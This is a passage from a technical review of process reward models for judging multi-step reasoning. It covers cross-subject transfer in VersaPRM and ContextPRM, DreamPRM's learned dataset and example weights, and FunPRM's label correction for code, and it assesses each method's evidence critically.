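Chen and colleagues also conclude that diverse training data improves performance, based on an experiment within mathematics. They compared PRMs trained on PRM800K, on *Math-Shepherd*, and on a combination of the two, using 400,000 samples from each to keep the amount of data equal. The PRM trained on the combined set was the most accurate in best-of-*N* tests on mathematics problems.

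Chen and colleagues' combined set is more varied than the other two, and they also filtered it for agreement between language models, which could improve a PRM even without a new source of data. The filter seems to have removed very little, since the combined set contains about 1.2 million samples and its two sources together contain 1.245 million. But Chen and colleagues also describe the same procedure as a way to annotate the steps, and new labels could improve the data without changing its size.

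Testing an unfiltered mixture, or a filtered version of each source, would separate the effect of mixing from the effect of filtering. Even then, the result would apply to mixing problems and labelling methods within mathematics, not to mixing subjects.

### One subject or all fourteen

Lee and colleagues trained each of their four verifiers on one MMLU-Pro subject at a time, such as law, tested it on the same subject, and compared it with the version trained on all 14. The difference between the two versions measures how much the other 13 subjects contribute to a subject that the training data already covers.

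The discriminative PRM and ORM both did much worse when trained on a single subject, and the ORM lost slightly more. The generative models lost little and improved in some subjects.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to how much data each type needs. Discriminative models need many examples, and an ORM gets only one label from each solution, which may be why its performance suffered more. A generative verifier starts from a language model that can already write a critique, so it has less to learn.

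If that explanation is right, having too little data may have hurt the discriminative models more than having too little variety. Law supplies 7,806 of the 84,098 training solutions, about 9%, and history supplies 1,275, or 1.5%. A verifier trained on history alone therefore had a dataset that was very small as well as narrow.

Zeng and colleagues kept the amount of data equal but used mathematics, the one subject their PRM already knew, while Lee and colleagues covered every subject but let the amount of data vary. To test whether variety helps when quantity is fixed, researchers could train one PRM on 7,800 law solutions and another on 7,800 solutions from all subjects, then test both on law.

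In these results, a discriminative verifier needed only for law still benefits from all the multi-subject data available, while a generative one can do nearly as well with law data alone.

### Coverage and transfer

A PRM trained on many subjects could improve on law in two ways. It could learn common legal rules, and the mistakes that language models make with them, from the law examples (coverage). It could also learn skills from chemistry, psychology and philosophy that help it judge legal arguments, such as detecting that a conclusion doesn't follow (transfer).

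Whether VersaPRM's gains come from coverage or transfer matters because no dataset covers every field. If they come from coverage, developers will need labelled solutions for each new field, and a PRM trained on the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects may be of little use in fields such as tax accounting or veterinary medicine. But if they come from transfer, a sufficiently varied dataset could be enough even for fields it doesn't include.

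Zeng and colleagues' main result doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because the training and test data cover the same 14 subjects. Their random selection doesn't either, since it also draws on all 14. Lee and colleagues test on new questions from medical and law exams, but their training data included health and law.

The standard way to separate coverage from transfer is to leave out one subject at a time. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), which is about automated planning and not reward models, gives a clear definition. If $D_d$ is the data from subject $d$, and $h$ is the held-out subject, then

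$$\text{training data} = \bigcup_{d \neq h} D_d, \qquad \text{test data} = D_h$$

The procedure repeats this for each subject. The paper distinguishes this procedure from multi-domain testing, in which the test problems are new but come from domains in the training data. By that definition, the VersaPRM experiment is a multi-domain test.

For law, two of the three figures needed are already known. The PRM gained 0.97 points before multi-subject training and 7.93 after it. A third PRM, trained on the 13 other subjects, would fall somewhere on this scale, and its position would give the share of the improvement due to transfer:

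$$\text{share} = \frac{G_{\text{without law}} - 0.97}{7.93 - 0.97}$$

If that PRM gained 6 points, the share would be 72%. If it gained 2 points, the share would be 15%, and most of the improvement would come from training on law questions. The smaller amount of data would hardly affect the comparison, because removing law takes away only 9% of it.

A result for one subject would be rough. In law, for example, each question changes the score by 0.7 points. Holding out each of the 14 subjects in turn and averaging the results would use all 2,059 test questions. This would require 14 training runs, which together process as much data as 13 runs on the full dataset.

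A careful version of this test would also have to account for overlap between subjects. Leaving out only law might still leave some legal material in the training data, because business questions can involve contracts and the category "other" could contain almost anything. Health and biology overlap too. Removing related subjects together would make the test stricter.

No PRM study from 2025 or 2026 appears to include a test of this kind. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists better generalisation across domains and standard evaluation protocols among the field's open challenges. Newer work often reports one score for a whole benchmark. *GPRM* (2026), for example, reports scores of 0.67 on MMLU-Pro and 0.71 on MATH for its 4-billion-parameter PRM. The gap is small, but the MMLU-Pro score combines all the subjects, including mathematics, so it is weak evidence of how the PRM performs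 on law or history.

### The nearest tests of transfer

Some experiments do test PRMs on material missing from their training data, although none of them is a full leave-one-subject-out test.

*MASPRM* (2025) measures how much worse a PRM does on a new dataset within the same broad area. Its PRM scores the intermediate work of several language models that solve a problem together. The researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on a related one, in both directions between GSM8K and MATH, and between MMLU (an older exam benchmark) and LogiQA (logic questions based on short texts). On average, the PRM did 5.8 points worse than one trained on the test dataset, but 7.6 points better than ranking steps by the probability the language model assigned them. It therefore kept a little over half of the advantage that a PRM trained on the test dataset had over that ranking method.

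The losses were similar in both areas, at 3.9 to 9.3 points in mathematics and 3.7 to 6.1 in the other pair. Even a small change of material therefore lowers performance noticeably, and a change from chemistry to law could well lower it more.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues ran a more extreme test with formal logic in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. They built a training set from logic problems and theorem proofs, using the programs Z3 and Isabelle to check each step. This produces labels without human markers or repeated sampling, but it works only for problems written in a formal language.

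An earlier version of the paper, *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers* (2025), reports that PRMs trained on this data outperformed the same language models without the training, and matched or beat leading PRMs trained on labels from people or stronger models. The tests included best-of-*N* selection on 12 benchmarks, among them MMLU and ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. None of this material was in the training data, so the PRMs learned something general about checking steps. But the 12 benchmarks also include the competition problems of MATH and AIME, so overall results could improve with almost no change in law or history.

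*ContextPRM* (2025) reports the test closest to the question about VersaPRM. It relabels Zeng and colleagues' data so that the PRM judges how each step follows from the one before. In one experiment, the researchers trained a separate PRM on each subject and tested each PRM on all the subjects. Like VersaPRM, these PRMs started from the Llama model trained on PRM800K. The PRM trained only on psychology beat majority voting by an average of 3.6 points, and the one trained only on philosophy by 3.4.

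Gains in the training subject alone can't explain those averages. The starting PRM had gained about 1 point on average, so psychology training added roughly 2.6. Psychology accuracy would have had to rise by more than 20 points to account for all of that, even if the average covered only the nine subjects furthest from mathematics. VersaPRM, trained on data from every subject, gained only 2.93 points in psychology, so most of the improvement must have come from subjects missing from the new training data.

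All the training and test solutions again come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so familiarity with that model's solutions and their format could account for part of the gain. But the physics solutions have the same format, and the PRM trained on them gained only 1.7 points on average, with almost as many solutions as the psychology PRM (6,680 and 7,901). Familiarity alone would have helped both PRMs about equally. The choice of training subject therefore affects how much carries over, at least for a PRM that learns to judge the links between steps.

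## Judging the link between steps instead of the facts in them

Judging a claim about contract law takes different knowledge from judging one about vitamins, but in both subjects a conclusion can fail to follow from what came before it. *ContextPRM*, which came out in September 2025 and appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, trains a PRM to judge whether each step follows from the previous one. Its researchers expected logic to carry over between subjects better than knowledge does. They kept VersaPRM's questions and solutions but changed the text that the PRM reads and the labels it learns from.

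### Reading two steps at a time

An ordinary PRM reads the question and every step so far. ContextPRM reads the question, the previous step and the current step, with special markers between them. For the first step, the question takes the place of the previous step. A solution with *k* steps becomes *k* separate training examples, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy on a shorter input:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \left[ c_t \log f(q, s_{t-1}, s_t) + (1 - c_t) \log\left(1 - f(q, s_{t-1}, s_t)\right) \right]$$

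Here $q$ is the question, $s_t$ is step *t*, and $c_t$ is 1 if the transition to that step holds and 0 if it doesn't. In an ordinary PRM, $f$ would depend on $q$ and $s_1, \dots, s_t$. When ContextPRM scores step 10, its input doesn't include steps 1 to 8.

The paper argues that a long prefix makes it hard for a PRM to find the part that matters for the current step, or to tell an isolated factual mistake from a faulty inference.

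### Stricter labels

The new labels come from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. It labels a step bad if the step contains a factual or calculation error, misreads the question, commits a logical fallacy or brings in something irrelevant. Correct but redundant steps still pass. These criteria are broader than the method's idea of judging the link between steps instead of the facts in them, because a false statement makes a step bad even if the reasoning around it is sound.

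Every step after the first wrong one is also labeled wrong. This rule suits a PRM that reads the whole solution, but it fits badly with a two-step input. If step 2 is false and steps 5 and 6 are consistent with each other, nothing in the input for step 6 explains why its label is 0. The trained model does not seem to follow the rule. In one biology solution in the paper, the first step scores 0.0240 and the next five all score 1.0000.

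*ContextPRM* compares the position of the first error under the old and new labels:

| Original verdict | Solutions | Unchanged | Error now earlier | Error now later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps correct | 36,935 | 27,823 | 9,112 (24.67%) | n/a |
| Contains an error | 47,163 | 18,931 | 26,904 (57.04%) | 1,328 (2.82%) |

GPT-4o-mini marked an error in about a quarter of the solutions that the original labeller had passed. In solutions already marked as wrong, it moved the error earlier about twenty times as often as later. The researchers call the new labels more precise, but they report no human check, and a labeller that too often rejected sound steps would produce the same pattern.

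There is some reason to suspect this, because GPT-4o-mini overturned a larger share of the "all correct" verdicts than the 17% that Zeng and colleagues overturned in their hand check. However, the hand check was too small to be conclusive.

Finding the first faulty step is also hard for stronger models. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, tested language models on 100 logic solutions of seven to ten steps. In the faulty ones, a program had inserted an error and recalculated the later steps to agree with it. GPT-4o, a larger model than the GPT-4o-mini used to label data for ContextPRM, found the first unsupported step only 16% of the time. GPT-5 found it 57.5% of the time and Gemini-3.1 82.5%. They did not test GPT-4o-mini, and ordinary exam solutions may be easier to check.

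### The gains in distant subjects

ContextPRM started from the same Llama-based PRM as VersaPRM, and the researchers tested it on the same MMLU-Pro questions. Under weighted voting, it beat majority voting by 6.5 points in the nine categories furthest from mathematics, where they measured gains of 2.2 points for VersaPRM and about 0.5 for the mathematics PRMs. Across all subjects, ContextPRM beat majority voting by 5.4 points.

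The lead over VersaPRM is 4.3 points, or about 56 of 1,300 questions. If the two PRMs led to different results on 300 questions and neither was better, the typical difference would be about 17 questions, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. Its size is less certain, because reports of VersaPRM's gain vary. Zeng and colleagues' figures work out to a gain of 3.31 points over the same nine categories, and *ContextPRM* gives 2.7 in another passage. Using 3.31, the lead is 3.2 points, which is still substantial.

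In mathematics, ContextPRM did 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM. The researchers describe this as a trade-off for generalising, but there were only about 150 mathematics questions, so the difference is three answers and could be chance.

The gain holds without voting to offset bad scores. Under best-of-*N*, ContextPRM beat majority voting by 6.3 points in the distant subjects. Best-of-*N* uses only the order of the scores, so ContextPRM must be ranking solutions well, not just giving more extreme scores.

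Two further PRMs separate the new labels from the new input. These are the gains over VersaPRM in the nine distant categories:

| Version | Input | Labels | Gain over VersaPRM, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels only | All steps so far | New | +0.84 |
| New input only | Previous and current step | Original | +1.07 |
| ContextPRM | Previous and current step | New | +4.3 |

Separately, the changes improve the score by about 11 and 14 questions, which could be chance. Together, they improve it by more than twice the sum of those gains. The researchers say this is because the labels have to match the input, and a model given one transition can't learn much from labels that depend on the whole solution. That is plausible, but the new labels also depend partly on earlier steps, since everything after an error counts as wrong. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training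 runs, so it is hard to know how much of the extra gain would reappear if someone retrained the four models.

The comparison also lacks a PRM given only the question and the current step. If that PRM did as well as ContextPRM, the link between steps could not be the reason for the gain.

### Training on a single subject

*Important Progress Achieved by the AI Research Team of H3I* (2026), a news release from Beihang University, which led the work, credits the method with strong results even in subjects missing from its training data. The 6.5-point gain can't support this, because the training data covered all nine categories. The relevant evidence comes from the experiment with a separate PRM for each subject, in which the psychology PRM improved mostly in subjects missing from its new data.

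Psychology gave the largest average gain, 3.6 points, followed by philosophy with 3.4, health with 2.9, physics with 1.7 and history with 1.2. The psychology PRM achieved at least half of the full model's gain with less than a tenth of the solutions.

*ContextPRM* explains the ranking by how much logic each subject involves. It classifies philosophy, psychology and health as logic-intensive, and physics and history as knowledge-intensive. The classification seems to have been fitted to the results, as it is hard to see why a health exam would need more logic and less knowledge than a physics exam.

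There are simpler explanations for the weak results in history and physics. History supplied very little training data. Physics had plenty, but its solutions resemble the mathematics the starting PRM was already trained on, and the researchers suggest that such a model gains more from unfamiliar subjects. The amount of data can't fully explain the differences, because philosophy had at most 3,184 solutions, less than half as many as physics, and gained twice as much.

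This is the best evidence so far that a PRM can improve on subjects missing from its multi-subject training data. It does not show that judging links caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't train standard PRMs on the same single subjects. A standard PRM trained only on psychology might also have improved in law.

### A false claim about a vitamin

One of the paper's examples asks which vitamin the body needs for beta-oxidation, the process that breaks down fatty acids. The answer is riboflavin, but the solution chooses biotin. These are its steps in shortened form, with their scores:

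| Step | ContextPRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Beta-oxidation breaks fatty acids down into acetyl-CoA | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 2. Biotin is a crucial cofactor for enzymes involved in it | 0.0107 | 0.9844 |
| 3. Biotin is therefore essential | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 4. The answer is biotin | 0.3418 | 1.0000 |

With VersaPRM, this wrong solution gets almost a full vote. With ContextPRM, its vote is about 90 times smaller.

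ContextPRM is clearly better here, but the error it caught is factual. Step 3 follows from step 2, and ContextPRM scored it accordingly. Step 2 is wrong because biotin does not have that role in beta-oxidation, and a reader who didn't already know this couldn't tell by comparing it with step 1. ContextPRM most likely gave step 2 a low score because its base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already learned the relevant biochemistry.

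Of the eight published solutions in which ContextPRM found an error that VersaPRM missed, six contain a factual error. Two of those six misstate what a writer named Shapiro claimed about surveys of drug use. Of the remaining two solutions, one starts from an irrelevant point and the other fails to consider all the options. None of the eight errors is a conclusion that doesn't follow from the previous step.

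Eight chosen examples are a small sample, and there is also evidence against what they suggest. An online summary of the conference version of *ContextPRM* describes an analysis of the cases that ContextPRM got right and VersaPRM got wrong. Most of the errors in those cases were logical, a category that includes misreading the question, and subjects with a larger share of logical errors improved more (a correlation of 0.80). If that analysis is sound, the new training did improve the detection of bad reasoning. The method would then be helping with both kinds of error, which its labels cover, but it would not be learning logic independent of subject knowledge.

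The failures also point to missing knowledge. In one law question, a sports fan gets into a fight with a group of three friends. One of them punches him and one hits him with a bottle, but he doesn't know who used the bottle. The man who threw the punch is liable for the head injury because the three acted in concert. The solution incorrectly concludes that the fan can't recover damages because he can't prove who struck him. This reasoning seems sound to a reader who doesn't know the rule, and neither PRM flagged the opening steps.

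Even so, ContextPRM gave the last line of that solution, which only states the chosen option, a score of 0.1143. VersaPRM's lowest score for any step was 0.8906. The last line follows from the line before it, so a model that judged only links should have given it a high score. ContextPRM may be partly judging whether the answer looks right, as an ORM does. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) found the same tendency in two other PRMs, whose scores tracked the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Judging the answer would help ContextPRM in the MMLU-Pro test, which counts only final answers.

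Training on pure logic is a better test of how far logic alone transfers to other subjects. Chi and Wang trained PRMs on about 20,000 machine-generated logic solutions, in which a program had verified each correct chain and the position of each inserted error. When choosing among eight solutions on seven logic benchmarks, their Llama-based PRM averaged 59.1%, compared with 52.8% for the untrained model. On the mathematics problems of *ProcessBench*, training raised the average F1 from 4.1 to 19.2, still well below even the *Math-Shepherd* PRM's 31.5. A PRM that has learned to check inferences still needs knowledge of the subject, and law probably demands at least as much knowledge as mathematics.

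*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in training language models. The researchers tried many ways to reward individual steps and found none that worked. Even the plausible rewards differed greatly between linear algebra and logical inference. They designed these rewards by hand or took them from a language model's judgments, so the result does not rule out a trained PRM that works in both domains.

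### Errors that two steps can't show

Chi and Wang call a step valid if its conclusion can be derived from the initial facts and all the earlier steps. A PRM that is given only the previous step can't apply this definition, so it can reject valid steps and accept invalid ones.

Suppose step 2 of a legal argument establishes that a buyer withdrew an offer on Monday. Steps 3 to 5 discuss the price, and step 6 concludes that the seller's acceptance on Tuesday created a contract. Step 6 contradicts step 2, but the model can't detect this because its input contains only the question and steps 5 and 6. It could detect the contradiction if the question mentioned the withdrawal.

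The model can also make the opposite mistake and reject a sound step. If step 7 combines results from steps 3 and 6, the model is shown only one of them, so step 7 may look unjustified. Both problems should become more common in longer solutions. MMLU-Pro solutions are often short (the vitamin example has four steps), so the test may understate the harm from the narrow window.

A PRM can model the links between steps without discarding the earlier ones. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* describes a model that reads the whole solution so far and estimates two probabilities at each step. One is the chance $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks reasoning that was valid until then. The other is the chance $\beta_t$ that it repairs an earlier error. If $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step *t*, then

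$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - \alpha_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose the reasoning is certainly valid after step 1, and step 2 has a 90% chance of breaking it. The score falls to 0.1. If step 3 has an 80% chance of repairing the error and a 5% chance of introducing a new one, the score rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.815. ContextPRM cannot reflect a repair in a comparable way, because step 2's low score would remain the lowest in the solution.

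The researchers trained this model on step labels from PRM800K and on mathematics solutions labelled only by outcome. It improved on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% in beam search, but all its training data came from mathematics, so that result is weak evidence of how it would judge a legal argument.

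## Learning how much each dataset and example should count

VersaPRM was trained on data from 14 subjects, with every solution weighted equally. Equal weighting is a reasonable default when one team has built all the data in the same way. Choosing weights is harder when a developer combines existing datasets, because each one can add easy questions and wrong labels along with new material.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DreamPRM* that this problem is worse for datasets that combine images with text than for text alone. Some questions in these datasets don't need the image. Cao and Xie (2025) give an example in *DreamPRM-1.5* from AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. The picture shows the life cycle of a flea, and the question asks for the stages from youngest to oldest. A model can answer from general knowledge about insects, so the example does little to train a PRM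 to check reasoning about images.

One remedy is to give each dataset a domain weight, a number that sets how much the dataset counts in the training loss. The idea comes from pretraining language models on text from many sources. *DoReMi* (2023) trains a small trial model and puts more weight on the domains where that model's loss most exceeds a reference model's. *DoGE* (2024) raises a domain's weight when training on it moves the model in the same direction as training on the target domains would.

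### How DreamPRM sets its weights

DreamPRM, released in May 2025, introduced learned domain weights to PRMs. Cao and colleagues took about 1,000 examples from each of 15 datasets of questions with images, covering science, charts, geometry and common sense. A language model that can read images answered each question in five fixed steps: restating the question, gathering evidence from the image, recalling background knowledge, reasoning, and concluding.

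The step labels are Monte Carlo estimates, kept as fractions. The team avoided questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because more sampling on them would have wasted computation.

The PRM, built on a 2-billion-parameter model, learns from all 15 datasets at once by minimising a weighted loss:

$$L_{\text{train}}(\phi, \alpha) = \sum_{k=1}^{15} \alpha_k L_k(\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the PRM's parameters, $\alpha_k$ is the weight of dataset *k*, and $L_k$ is the sum of squared differences between the PRM's scores and the labels in that dataset. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary training.

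This loss can't be used to choose the weights, because it is lowest when they are all zero. DreamPRM therefore judges them on separate data, the meta set, which consists of about 1,000 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images in 30 subjects. The PRM scores whole solutions to these questions, and the outer loss compares each score with the outcome:

$$L_{\text{meta}}(\phi) = \sum_j \left( s_j(\phi) - r_j \right)^2$$

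The score $s_j$ combines the step scores of solution *j* into one number between 0 and 1 (DreamPRM adds up their log-odds), and $r_j$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A solution with a score of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the loss if its final answer is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. The meta set needs only an answer key, so it takes much less work to build than a set of step labels.

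This is bi-level optimisation. The inner loop fits the PRM under the current weights, and the outer loop changes the weights so that the fitted PRM does better on the meta set. Training a new PRM to completion for every change of weights would take far too much compute, so the two loops alternate. DreamPRM starts with all weights at 1.0 and updates the PRM five times for each weight update. The whole run took about 10 hours on two A100 GPUs.

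### Why a dataset gains or loses weight

The simplest case has one PRM update before each update of the weights. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of dataset *k*'s loss, which points in the direction where that loss rises fastest. A step of size $\beta$ then moves the PRM's parameters to

$$\phi' = \phi - \beta \sum_k \alpha_k g_k$$

Each extra unit of weight on dataset *k* shifts $\phi'$ by $-\beta g_k$. If $g_{\text{meta}}$ is the gradient of the meta loss at $\phi'$, the chain rule gives

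$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{meta}}(\phi')}{\partial \alpha_k} = -\beta \, g_{\text{meta}} \cdot g_k$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The derivative is then negative, so more weight on the dataset would lower the meta loss, and the outer loop raises the weight. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the outer loop lowers the weight.

Suppose a PRM has only two parameters, the step size is 0.1 and the meta gradient is (1, 0). Dataset A has the gradient (0.8, 0.1) and dataset B has (−0.2, 0.9). The dot products with the meta gradient are 0.8 and −0.2, so the derivatives are −0.08 for A and +0.02 for B. A's weight therefore rises and B's falls. B's gradient is longer, so B would change the PRM more, but mostly in a direction that doesn't affect the loss on the meta set.

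A domain weight therefore measures how well a dataset agrees with the meta set, which is not quite the same as quality. Random label errors push the gradient in all directions and largely cancel out, and very easy examples produce small gradients because the PRM already predicts their labels. So on average, a useless dataset would stay near its starting weight, and a dataset's weight would fall steadily only if its gradients opposed those of the meta set.

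DreamPRM's final weights range from 0.55 for AI2D to 1.49 for M3CoT, a set of science questions that need several steps of reasoning, so an M3CoT example counts 2.7 times as much as an AI2D example. Cao and colleagues conclude that the weights separate informative datasets from easy or noisy ones, which fits the examples they show. FigureQA, a set of questions about charts, also ended near 1.5, but its resemblance to the meta set could explain that weight equally well, since MMMU also includes charts.

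### Results with weighted datasets

Cao and colleagues tested DreamPRM on three benchmarks of mathematics with images (WeMath, MathVista and MathVision) and two of more general questions (MMVet and MMStar). InternVL-2.5-8B-MPO wrote eight solutions per question, and each PRM chose one. These are the results in percent correct:

| Selection method | WeMath | MathVista | MathVision | MMVet | MMStar |
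|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 51.7 | 65.4 | 20.4 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| Majority voting | 56.4 | 67.1 | 20.7 | 57.4 | 59.6 |
| Unweighted PRM | 54.2 | 67.2 | 20.6 | 58.9 | 60.8 |
| PRM, data chosen by CaR rule | 54.7 | 67.5 | 21.0 | 60.6 | 61.1 |
| PRM, data chosen by s1 rule | 57.1 | 65.8 | 20.2 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| DreamPRM | 57.4 | 68.9 | 22.1 | 61.4 | 62.3 |

DreamPRM beat the unweighted PRM by 1.5 to 3.2 points and majority voting by 1.0 to 4.0. CaR and s1 select data with hand-made rules instead of learned weights. CaR groups questions into clusters and keeps the highest-ranked ones, while s1 selects for quality, difficulty and diversity. DreamPRM beat the better of the two on each benchmark by a smaller margin, 0.3 to 1.4 points.

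The lead over the unweighted PRM on MathVista is 17 questions out of 1,000, which alone could be chance. A lead on all five benchmarks is more convincing, but all five results come from the same trained PRM, and Cao and colleagues do not report repeating the training with a different random seed.

DreamPRM also worked with generators it had not been trained on. When it chose among eight solutions by o4-mini, accuracy on MathVista rose to 85.2%, from 80.6% for a single answer. The paper gives no majority-voting result for o4-mini, so it is unclear how much of this gain needed a PRM.

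Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without bi-level optimisation, accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points over the five benchmarks. Replacing the outer loss with one that doesn't combine the step scores lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. Dropping the five-step prompt lowered it by 2.5, so the format of the solutions apparently mattered about as much as the weights did.

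Without bi-level optimisation, the PRM scored 65.4 on MathVista, compared with 67.2 for the unweighted PRM. It was also 1.9 points lower on MMStar, but 2.3 points higher on MMVet. These differences are puzzling because if no outer loop adjusts the weights, they should all stay at 1, and the two PRMs should match.

Cao and colleagues do not say how they trained this version. The weights and the PRM may have been trained together on the training loss, which would push all the weights down regardless of quality. The result could also come from ordinary variation between training runs. A copying error is also possible, since the scores on MathVista and MMStar, 65.4 and 58.9, are exactly those of a single answer. If the cause is variation between runs, two nearly identical PRMs can differ by about 2 points, which is as large as most of DreamPRM's gains. The comparison with the unweighted PRM shows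 the effect of the weights better than this ablation does.

A later test by another group found a smaller benefit. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, ran DreamPRM's published code on a different collection of training data, VisualPRM400K. They used InternVL3-8B both as the base of the PRM and as the generator, trained each PRM with three random seeds, and chose among 16 solutions:

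| Selection method | MathVision | MathVerse (images only) | MathVista | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 33.2 | 47.5 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 54.3 |
| Unweighted PRM | 32.6 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
| DreamPRM | 34.8 | 51.2 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 55.6 |

DreamPRM's average lead over the unweighted PRM is 0.6 points, and nearly all of it comes from MathVision. Individual benchmark scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.2 points, so the lead could be chance. Qiao and colleagues were testing their own method, which averaged 56.5, so they had less reason to find the best settings for DreamPRM. Their training data may also have been more even in quality, which would leave less for the weights to correct.

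They also compared each PRM's step scores with the measured share of continuations that succeeded. DreamPRM's scores had a mean squared error of 0.230, against 0.209 for the unweighted PRM. This is not surprising, because DreamPRM's outer loss depends only on the combined score for a whole solution. A developer who wants to read each score as a probability would do better with the unweighted PRM.

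### A weight for every example

With a single weight per dataset, the flea question counts as much as every other question in AI2D, including hard ones that do need the diagram. DreamPRM-1.5, released in September 2025, gives each training example its own weight. The gradient rule stays the same, except that it uses each example's gradient instead of a whole dataset's.

Cao and Xie tried two ways to store the weights. The "instance table" is a list with one adjustable number per example. It can give similar examples different weights, but it grows with the dataset. The "instance net" is a small neural network that takes the PRM's internal representation of an example and outputs a weight. It gives similar weights to examples with similar representations, and its main version has only 41 parameters regardless of the dataset's size.

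Training was unstable at first because the two loops learned at different speeds. With 1,000 examples, the table's weights settled before the PRM had adapted to them, and the losses kept oscillating. With 100,000 examples, the weights hardly moved from their starting values. A weight in the table can change only when its example comes up, which, for a fixed number of training steps, happens a hundredth as often with 100,000 examples as with 1,000. The table worked best with 10,000 examples and the network with 100,000.

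Two further changes helped keep training stable. Cao and Xie first trained the PRM in the ordinary way on 20,000 examples, so that it could give sensible scores when the outer loop started. They also kept every weight between 0 and 2. Without the initial training, accuracy fell by 1.6 points for the table and 1.7 for the network.

For the main test, GPT-5-mini wrote eight answers to each of the 900 questions in MMMU's validation set. The meta set came from MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, and left out the validation questions.

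| Selection method | % correct |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 80.0 |
| Majority voting | 81.4 |
| PRM without data selection | 79.1 |
| PRM, data chosen by s1 rule | 80.2 |
| DreamPRM, weight per dataset | 81.2 |
| DreamPRM-1.5, network | 83.6 |
| DreamPRM-1.5, table | 84.6 |

The PRM without data selection did no better than choosing randomly among the eight answers. Per-dataset weights brought it up to the level of majority voting, which needs no training. Only per-example weights clearly beat voting, by 2.2 points (about 20 questions) with the network and 3.2 points (about 29 questions) with the table.

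These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Cao and Xie chose the number of training examples and the size of the network in trials on the same 900 questions, with half as the meta set and half as the test set. In those trials, accuracy varied with the number of examples by 2.6 points for the table and 2.7 for the network, so picking the best setting gave both versions an advantage that majority voting did not have.

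The advantage over the original DreamPRM also disappears on other benchmarks. Both papers report best-of-8 results with InternVL-2.5-8B-MPO on WeMath, MathVista, MathVision and MMStar. The original averaged 52.7 over the four, the network 52.5 and the table 52.4. The weighting isn't the only difference, since the new PRM started from a model half the size and used different training data, but the comparison gives no sign that weights per example generalise better than weights per dataset.

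Besides ranking the examples, the network's weights gradually stopped training, because they were large early on and shrank towards zero as the outer loss fell. Cao and Xie compare the network to a "loss scheduler". Some of its benefit may therefore come from stopping at the right time, which a developer could also do with an unweighted PRM by checking it regularly on the meta set.

### Correcting labels instead of weighting data

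Lowering the weight of a badly labelled example also discards whatever was right about it. Later work from the same laboratory uses the outer loop to correct the labels instead. *DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach for programming, and *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account with more tests.

Both systems prompt a language model to divide its program into functions, and the PRM scores each function as a step. Labels for unfinished programs come from Monte Carlo sampling and are noisy. Unit tests provide much more reliable labels for finished programs because they run the code and check its output. FunPRM keeps a table with an adjustable correction for each noisy label. After one PRM update on the corrected labels, the outer loop checks the PRM on finished programs. The loop raises a label if training the PRM to score that unfinished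 program higher would also bring its scores for finished programs closer to their test results.

The correction has shown very little benefit so far. On 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, with o4-mini as the generator, the PRM reached 80.2% without the correction and 80.9% with it, a difference of one problem. An ORM reached 79.4%. *FunPRM* describes a larger PRM than *DreamPRM-Code* does, and eight candidate programs instead of four, yet it reports the same 80.2% and 80.9%, so it can't independently confirm the result.

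The evidence for FunPRM as a whole is stronger. With four other generators, it beat an ORM by 0.9 to 2.7 points on 454 LiveCodeBench problems and by 0.7 to 4.2 points on 340 BigCodeBench problems. Those tests did not include a version without the correction, so the gains may come from using functions as steps. Without further training, FunPRM also did better than generating a single program on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, whose problems are new but still in Python.

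Law has no equivalent of a unit test. Correcting step labels to match a law exam's answer key could mark faulty steps as correct, as Monte Carlo labeling already does.

### How much depends on the meta set

The choice of meta set can strongly affect the weights. In the worked example, dataset B loses weight when the meta gradient is (1, 0). If the meta gradient were (0, 1) and the training datasets stayed the same, the derivatives would be −0.01 for A and −0.09 for B. Both weights would rise, and under plain gradient descent B's would rise nine times as fast as A's.

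Tuning a PRM on a mathematics meta set could therefore put low weights on the data that would help it with law. Gaps in the training data are harder to fix. If none of the training datasets contains any contract law, a meta set of contract questions can only shift weight toward the datasets that are most useful for those questions.

DreamPRM's results suggest that the meta set need not match the target tasks exactly. Weights learned from a meta set drawn from MMMU helped on five other benchmarks, including some made up of mathematics problems or everyday questions. But MMMU is unusually broad, with subjects from art to medicine, so this is weak evidence about how well a narrow meta set would work.

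Cao and Xie offer a more direct test. They used the test questions themselves as the meta set and measured how much accuracy improved. The PRM still trained only on the training data, and the test questions influenced it only through the weights. These results come from their trials on the two halves of the MMMU validation set:

| Type of weights | Training examples | Learned numbers | Meta set separate from test, % correct | Test questions as meta set, % correct |
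|---|---|---|---|---|
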